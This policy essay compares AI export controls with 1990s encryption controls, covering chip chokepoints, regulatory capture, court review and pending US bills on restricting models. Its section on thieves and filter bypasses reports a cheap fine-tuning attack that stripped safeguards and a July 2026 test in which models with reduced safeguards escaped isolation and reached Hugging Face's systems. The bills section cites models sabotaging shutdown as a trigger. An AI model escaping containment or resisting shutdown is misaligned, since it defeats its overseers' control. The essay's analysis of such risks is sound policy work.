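The encryption controls had a large effect partly because most of the world bought its software from American companies. That is less true of AI. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, measures usage in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of its tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The week before, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

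These figures overstate how much the world relies on Chinese AI. OpenRouter's data exclude ChatGPT use and what companies buy directly from developers and cloud providers. Its customers also still spend about 74 per cent of their money on closed models. If those models handle 22 per cent of the tokens, customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open ones, presumably because the closed models are better at work that matters to them. An American control would therefore have little effect on cheap, routine use, but it could still affect difficult work, including advanced hacking.

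### What money, servers and chips change

Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place a technology must pass through to reach users. Encryption had few, because one programmer could write PGP at home and anyone could run it on an ordinary computer.

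Cost is one of several chokepoints in frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so staying at the frontier would cost 8 to 43 times as much after three years. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier, but he also counts dozens of strong Chinese companies.

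Developers can also control access to closed models by keeping them on their own servers. Customers never receive the weights, so they cannot pass the model on as users passed on PGP. They can, however, train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. American developers accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and Moussouris agrees that it has helped them. If it has helped a great deal, cutting off access to American models could make Chinese models fall further behind. Encryption developers had no similar leverage, because a programmer who knew how a cipher worked needed nothing more from its inventor. A cutoff would still be hard to enforce, because a Chinese laboratory could buy access through a middleman. To block it, a developer would need to know who its customers were, which Anthropic could not establish in June.

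The main chokepoint is chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours export controls, also includes advanced memory, technical know-how and the networks that link chips. It argues that controls on these delay China and give the United States time to deploy its own AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that chip controls and limited capital held back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Moonshot later stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of newspaper reports.

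#### Whether the chip controls have worked

Critics reply that Chinese developers have kept up anyway. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that these developers can make their models more efficient and that the controls did not prevent DeepSeek's success. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls. A Just Security article on the technological rivalry between America and China accepts that controls still impose costs and delays in some sectors, such as chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer decide who leads in AI.

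Published estimates of the lag show no steady trend. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's December estimate was also about three months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A lag that stays at three to six months would not show whether chip controls slow China down, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come without them. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales might have tested this, but Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips.

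All these estimates compare publicly available models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned that the gap may actually be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If reviews delay American releases, open models will appear to be catching up even if the leading laboratories are pulling ahead.

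Chip controls can slow the training of new dangerous models, but they do much less to stop people from using models that already exist. Gomes notes that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and that people can run smaller open models on their own computers. He also argues that restrictions push users from services that can be monitored to ones that can't, though his best evidence is chip smuggling, which involves hardware rather than models.

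### Ciphers, hosted models and published weights

A model that customers reach over the internet is called a hosted model. It has little in common with 1990s encryption, while a model with published weights has a good deal:

| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted frontier model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to reproduce | One skilled programmer's time | Very large, and rising two to three and a half times a year | Almost nothing to copy, though the largest models need costly servers to run |
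| Suppliers | Hundreds of foreign companies by 1999 | Three American companies at the frontier | Dozens of Chinese developers and some American ones |
| Recall | Impossible | Possible within hours | Impossible |
| Foreign availability | Products of similar average quality by 1999 | Open equivalents about three months behind overall, and six or seven on hacking | Worldwide on the day of release |

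Officials can control a hosted model more tightly than they ever controlled encryption, but for a shorter time. The 40-bit limit stayed in force for years while faster computers weakened the protection it allowed. A control on a hosted model will probably lose most of its effect within a few months, when an open model catches up. To keep hostile governments away from the best hacking tools, officials would have to restrict each new model in turn, which they could do for as long as American companies stayed ahead.

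The time open models take to match the April jump in hacking ability would help show how long these controls can last. If they take four to seven months, as with earlier models, a control on any one model gives a short time for repairs. If they take more than a year, cost and scarce chips are a stronger barrier than the history of encryption suggests. AISI and Epoch AI already run the necessary tests. It is harder to measure how much distillation helps open models catch up. The best evidence would be a change in the lag after American developers found a reliable way to prevent distillation.

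### Officials who choose the customers

The executive branch is the most obvious candidate to capture the controls, because it already holds them. It could use them to favour friendly companies and punish critics. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have shown how a government can gain power over others by controlling a hub they depend on. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of CoCom, describes how, on this view, China's reliance on imported chips looks like a powerful weapon for Washington. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* applies the idea to the government's treatment of companies at home, arguing that the second Trump administration uses control over such hubs to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

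The article concerns the executive order of 2 June, which did not define the "trusted partners" who would get a model early or say how long their early access would last. In principle, a model could stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. But the article also predicted that courts would immediately stop any attempt at compulsory licensing without a plausible statutory basis. Ten days after the order, Commerce found a basis in export law, and the one customer who sued dropped the case before a judge ruled.

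Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI plan, called the result a de facto, involuntary licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. If he is right, officials were improvising in June, which is different from favouring particular companies. But without written criteria, officials could easily favour some companies, and it would be hard to prove that they had.

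There is little evidence that Commerce acted out of hostility to Anthropic, although a court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced models. This gives the government a great deal of influence over private companies, but it does not appear to be aimed at Anthropic alone.

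Comparing how officials treated models with similar test results would provide better evidence. The government has the scores, the dates it cleared each model, and its reasons for approving some partners and refusing others. If a developer with friends in the White House got quick approval for a model that had tested as dangerous as one the government held back, that would be strong evidence of capture. Two cases, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are too few to show a pattern.

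#### The case for a power to block releases

The risk of favouritism has to be weighed against the risk of leaving every release decision to the developer, who earns money from a release while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. One OpenAI executive told Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally." The case against leaving the decision to the developer is stronger for open weights, because nobody can reverse a mistaken release.

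Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that June, days before his company received Lutnick's letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that he endorsed compulsory testing before release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with government power to block unsafe models. They consider this a reversal of Anthropic's earlier position and say the administration then "invoked exactly that authority" against the company.

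The FDA decides on new drugs under a statute, using published standards that apply to every company. In the June letter, Lutnick used a power over exports to restrict two models from one company, and he published no standard. Someone can believe, as Amodei does, that governments need to be able to stop a dangerous release and still object to the letter. But the episode is a problem for people who want such a power, because it is an example of how an administration might use it when alarmed and in a hurry.

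### Developers who help to write the rules

Large developers have had privileged access to the rules. The executive order called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other outside group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the finished version to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for the framework to be published. Just Security noted that one law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early if they wanted to become trusted partners.

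A company that knows the tests can prepare for them, while one that does not may lose weeks. Just Security argues that the leading companies also gain legitimacy from working with the government and can use it to keep competitors out. OpenAI published its own proposals on the day of the order and planned to press for compulsory evaluations. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows that companies acted deliberately, but not that they moved policy away from the public interest, because compulsory evaluations may well serve it.

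The leading developers also have good reasons to dislike the reviews. In a passage reprinted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that a model earns good profits only in the few months before competitors catch up, and that each week of delay reduces them. By Raschka's figures, a 30-day review could use up about a third of a 93-day lead, unless the review took place while the developer was finishing the model. Ball added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve the 100 or so companies that Washington might approve. He has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The framework reportedly exempts open models, so for now small developers who publish their weights don't have to follow the rules, though they may not have been shown them.

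Restrictions on cheap Chinese models would benefit the large closed developers more clearly. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation, a White House memorandum, and work on bills in both houses of Congress. The Shanghai university calls distillation a widely accepted technique and has an obvious interest in defending it, but American developers also have an interest in describing a low-cost competitor as a national security threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare.

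Industry is divided over restricting open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and other companies build products on open weights, so a rule that helped OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt them. In the 1990s nearly all software companies wanted encryption controls relaxed, but a fight over open models would set large companies against one another, and officials could find support on either side.

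Some people suspect that the developers want safety rules in order to limit competition among themselves. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Rivals who agree to slow down could keep prices high, but public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and companies that want to fix prices rarely ask officials for permission first.

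If the companies have to hand over internal papers in the case, those could show whether executives discussed how a slowdown would affect prices or smaller rivals. For the framework, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of its text with the requests developers made while officials were writing it. If its thresholds and deadlines followed those requests and burdened newcomers without making anyone safer, that would be strong evidence of capture. The White House has both the text and the requests, and has refused to release key parts of them.

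### Thieves and people who get past the filters

Outsiders can defeat a control without any influence over policy. Most of the known cases are bypasses, where a user tricks a model or changes it so that its safeguards fail. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who weakened the safeguards of one of OpenAI's closed models for less than $0.20 by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples. The researchers did not need to steal anything, because OpenAI sold this training as a service. Closed models have improved since then, but any service that lets customers adjust a model also gives them some way to adjust its safeguards.

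A bypass weakens a control but does not give the outsider control of it. Theft of the weights would be more serious, because the thief could run the model without filters and nobody could withdraw it. The size of the file offers some protection. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little more than six hours, long enough for a careful company to notice. But a patient intruder could take it in small pieces over weeks, unless the company replaced the model first.

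Official testing also gives attackers new targets. The government may get access to a model weeks before its release, and testers switch off safeguards to measure its full capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped and reached Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than the models. If a leading developer can make this mistake, so can an agency or a contractor, and an intruder who reached such a test system would find a powerful model with its safeguards off.

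Intruders have taken over built-in government access before, in Greek telephone exchanges and probably in Juniper's firewalls. No one has publicly shown that they have done the same with the weights or test systems of a leading AI developer, but this is only mildly reassuring, since Juniper took three years to notice the change in its software. Showing that no theft has happened would take regular inspections by outsiders who could see both the developers' and the government's access logs. Stolen weights lose value as open models catch up, so a thief would gain most from the models that officials have tried hardest to restrict.

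## Safeguards proposed to hold a control to its purpose

Outsiders cannot determine who has captured the AI controls while officials can keep their rules secret and rarely have to defend them in court. Lawyers, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed requiring officials to state a control's purpose and criteria and give reasons for each decision. They have also proposed ending controls on a fixed date, or once foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere, and giving courts, Congress or independent experts more power to check the officials. Export law already contains weak versions of some of these safeguards.

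### Court review under export law

A company can normally sue over a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary. The same law normally requires agencies to ask for public comment before they adopt a rule. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of this. The president has to tell two congressional committees in advance about changes to the export regulations and explain them. But a letter to one company does not change the regulations, so this duty probably did not apply to the June letter to Anthropic.

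One reason to exclude lawsuits is that a foreign buyer could collect the goods while a judge considered the case. Another is that the officials' evidence may come from spies. An appendix published by the National Academies on the older Export Administration Act, which also excluded most lawsuits, argued that Congress could safely allow more lawsuits if judges decided only nonpolitical questions.

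Companies can still claim that an agency went beyond its legal powers, but they seldom win. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denied. Congress had told Commerce to list foreign parties under a policy on weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. It had mentioned human rights only in a separate clause on foreign policy. The judges upheld the listing anyway, because another clause lets Commerce take "any other action" that is needed to carry out the Act and not otherwise prohibited by law.

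To win such a case, a company has to show three things:

1. Congress ruled out court review only by implication, not expressly.
2. The company has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The judges repeated an earlier description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support such a claim. That matters for the June letter, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's worldwide licence requirement rested partly on a regulation about named countries. This was probably the letter's weakest point, but a court might have refused to consider it. Moloney (2025) found that Entity List decisions also receive little review by judges, and that they often lack transparency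 and involve long delays.

### Whether model weights are speech

Constitutional claims can get around most of these limits, and Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger used such claims to get judges to consider the encryption rules. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour. The ruling in Junger's case still stands, and it protects source code as speech while letting the government regulate what the code does.

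Model weights are harder to classify than source code, which people write and read, because training produces weights and computers use them. They may be closer to machine-readable object code, to which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did not extend protection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The EFF, which supported the encryption lawsuits, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns. Developers also publish weights so that researchers can study and change them, which resembles publishing a scientific result. The judges in *Junger* compared code to a musical score. Weights are more like a piano roll, which a machine plays and hardly anyone reads, but which someone may still publish for the music.

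Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that designers of a licensing system should build in First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. The best-known protections of this kind come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the judge ruled had to be brief.

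Mark and Scher think an approval system for releasing models could survive a challenge if it had enough procedural safeguards. They expect courts to be much stricter about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

In 1996, rules like those in *Freedman* would have helped Bernstein, who wanted to publish code and spent years waiting for a final answer. They would have done less for a company selling 56-bit software, whose complaint was commercial. They would not have fit the June letter well either, since Anthropic was selling access to its models and had not published their weights. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech argued, though, in the lawsuit it later dropped, that the model and its answers were "informational materials", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*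 Congress exempted such materials from the emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions.

### Three bills before Congress

Three pending bills would change who can restrict AI models and how:

| | Remote Access Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed the House on 12 January 2026, then went to the Senate Banking Committee | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and sent to two committees | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, in committee in late August |
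| Who decides | Commerce | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| New power | Require licences for foreign use over a network | Suspend or restrict a model | Order a developer to slow or shut down a model |
| Trigger | A possible serious risk to national security or foreign policy | An imminent catastrophic risk | A listed type of incident that has already happened |
| Expiry of an order | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
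| Ordinary court review | No | Only after a final order | Yes |

#### Remote access

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, the FDD's advocacy arm, was still promoting the bill in late June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let Commerce license foreign use of a controlled item over the internet, which would settle the main legal question about the June letter in the government's favour.

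The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add few safeguards. It does not amend the section that bars ordinary lawsuits, so the new power would have the same protection from judges. Commerce would have to keep two committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill defined remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition the House passed refers to any "foreign person". A later official could therefore apply the law to a Canadian programmer, as Lutnick did, even if members thought they were voting for something narrower.

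#### Emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would impose the most limits on officials. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced it, and Representative Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a summary. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could restrict such a model if the model presented an imminent risk of materially contributing to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve a weapon, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

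An emergency order would work as follows:

1. Commerce warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It then issues a provisional order stating the risk and what would end the restriction.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer its evidence and prove its case.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, Commerce must issue a final order with a written finding.
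4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless Commerce makes a new finding.

The Commerce Department would have to lift an order once the risk had passed and send each order to Congress within three days. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Shutdown capability

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the bill, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Homeland Security could order a developer to act after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have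 to obey in the meantime, and could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also contains a clause that is open to repurposing. It would require developers to be able to suspend any user whom the department identified as likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service. After an incident, officials could order such suspensions if they were proportionate. This power goes well beyond stopping a runaway model. The bill gives the decision to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

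### Purposes, criteria and reasons

A purpose clause limits officials only if it is narrow and a judge can enforce it. *Changji* shows the risk of a broad clause, because Commerce could rely on one to go beyond the specific policy Congress had tied to the list. In 1996 the export law's broad references to national security and foreign policy would have covered key recovery fairly easily. A statute that allowed encryption controls only to protect foreign intelligence gathering would have made it much harder for officials to ask for a system designed around police requests.

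The FRONTIER Act's purpose is narrow enough that Commerce would have struggled to use it against Fable 5 if the bypass exposed only minor flaws. But Lutnick had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Officials could argue that a letter citing that risk did not depend on an imminent catastrophic risk, and keep using export law. A ban on other routes would work better if it covered any restriction on a model's release, whatever reason officials gave.

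Published criteria would have made little difference in 1996, because the key recovery rule already specified what companies had to promise. They would have mattered more in June 2026, because Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against them before release. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for acting without any. Written reasons would also have helped. Soon after the letter, Just Security urged Commerce to explain the threat and the steps needed to remove it. The FRONTIER Act would require the order itself to include that explanation.

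The public would not necessarily see those reasons, because Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The bill also gives Commerce a perverse incentive not to publish methods for assessing a risk, since it must apply any published methods before making a finding.

Publishing criteria can also help people evade a control. Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the published limits, and a hacker who knew which attacks officials tested could look for others. Officials could reduce this problem by keeping the test questions secret while still publishing the harm they aim to prevent, the deadlines and the standard of proof.

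### Expiry dates and foreign equivalents

The expiry date in the 1996 bargain helped because officials had to decide what came next, and they relaxed the rule. However, presidents used emergency powers to keep the export regulations themselves in force for years after the statute behind them had lapsed. An expiry date therefore needs a rule about which other powers officials may use afterwards, as well as a requirement to make a fresh case for renewal.

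The June controls ended after 18 days, so a 45-day limit would not have shortened them, but it might have weakened Commerce's remaining threat to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could not issue a second provisional order on the same grounds without materially different facts, and a broken promise is not in itself an imminent catastrophe. Such a rule also lets a foreign government wait for a control to lapse, and officials may lose time rewriting findings about a danger that has not changed.

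A duty to lift controls once equivalent products were available abroad would have had its greatest effect in 1996, when President Clinton let officials ignore foreign products. Without that permission, the government would have had to defend its limits against a growing list of foreign competitors. Officials could still have argued that many of the foreign products were poor, or that none matched encryption built into a popular American office program. The duty would probably have freed simple encryption products before Microsoft's.

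Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says export law still lets Commerce lift controls on this ground, but only item by item. It argues that officials should also consider foreign models when judging whether American ones are dangerous. For Fable 5, the result would have depended on what officials compared. Other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the hacking demonstration that alarmed Commerce, which would have favoured lifting the control at once. But no open model could match the best closed models at difficult attacks, which would have favoured keeping it for months. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it exempts information that people can get from public sources, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

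### Judges and Congress

Ordinary court review would probably have been the most useful safeguard in 1996. A judge could have asked what a promise of key recovery had to do with foreign intelligence, and the Bureau had no good answer. But courts can review a control only if someone sues. Encryption companies were afraid of annoying the agency that would review their next product, and Anthropic negotiated with Commerce while one of its customers went to court. Court review would work better if customers and competitors could bring cases too.

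Even the FRONTIER Act would probably not have brought the June dispute before a judge. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. Commerce could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in an ordinary lawsuit. The bill's sponsors have a reasonable motive for delaying review, since a court order restoring a dangerous model could do irreversible harm. A judge could instead review the evidence in private within a week, while the restriction stayed in force.

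Reporting to Congress is less burdensome but weaker. Congress knew about key recovery in 1996, and the next year a House committee tried to make it compulsory. In June 2026, four members of the House had to write to Lutnick with basic questions about his letter. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a power to override restrictions on models as well. It worries that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's. The main objection comes from the debate over chips, where the Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* argues that a congressional veto would make American suppliers seem unreliable and push customers to design their products without American parts. An override that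 could only lift restrictions would largely avoid that problem.

### Permission from more than one party

Dividing authority between government departments has a poor record. In 1992 it kept the State Department from relaxing encryption controls, and in 1996 the Justice Department's vote on licences strengthened the case for key recovery. If Lutnick had needed the Defense Department's consent in June 2026, the decision would have gone to Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the letter. All these officials answered to the president. Requiring several agencies to agree can also entrench a control, unless their agreement is needed only to impose it and any one of them can lift it.

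The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, which would warn Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce would license these organisations, developers would pay them, and the secretary could issue an order without their agreement. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create an independent authority to test and possibly license advanced models. Such a body would be harder for a president to direct, though the companies it regulated would still have a strong incentive to influence it.

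Engineers could also design AI chips to require several parties' approval for any instruction to shut down or limit a large computation. A chip might store the public keys of five parties, such as its maker, an American agency, a court and two allied governments, and obey such an instruction only if at least three of them had signed it with their private keys. A thief with two keys could not authorize an instruction, and the system would still work if two parties lost their keys. Clipper's designers split each key between two agents, but both agents belonged to the executive branch.

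The weak point is the software that counts the signatures. If the manufacturer can update that software alone, it can change the rule from three signatures to one. A government that compels the manufacturer could do the same, as could an intruder who steals its update key. Juniper's intruders needed to change only one constant. Updates would therefore have to require the same three signatures, which would slow urgent security repairs.

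Dividing the keys among several holders, especially if one were a court, would have made the 1996 recovery system harder to misuse. It would not have stopped officials from using export licences to get the system built. It also would not have helped Anthropic, which switched off its servers because Lutnick threatened it with penalties. Even if a lock on a chip kept an agency from acting alone through the chip, the agency could still threaten the company by letter.
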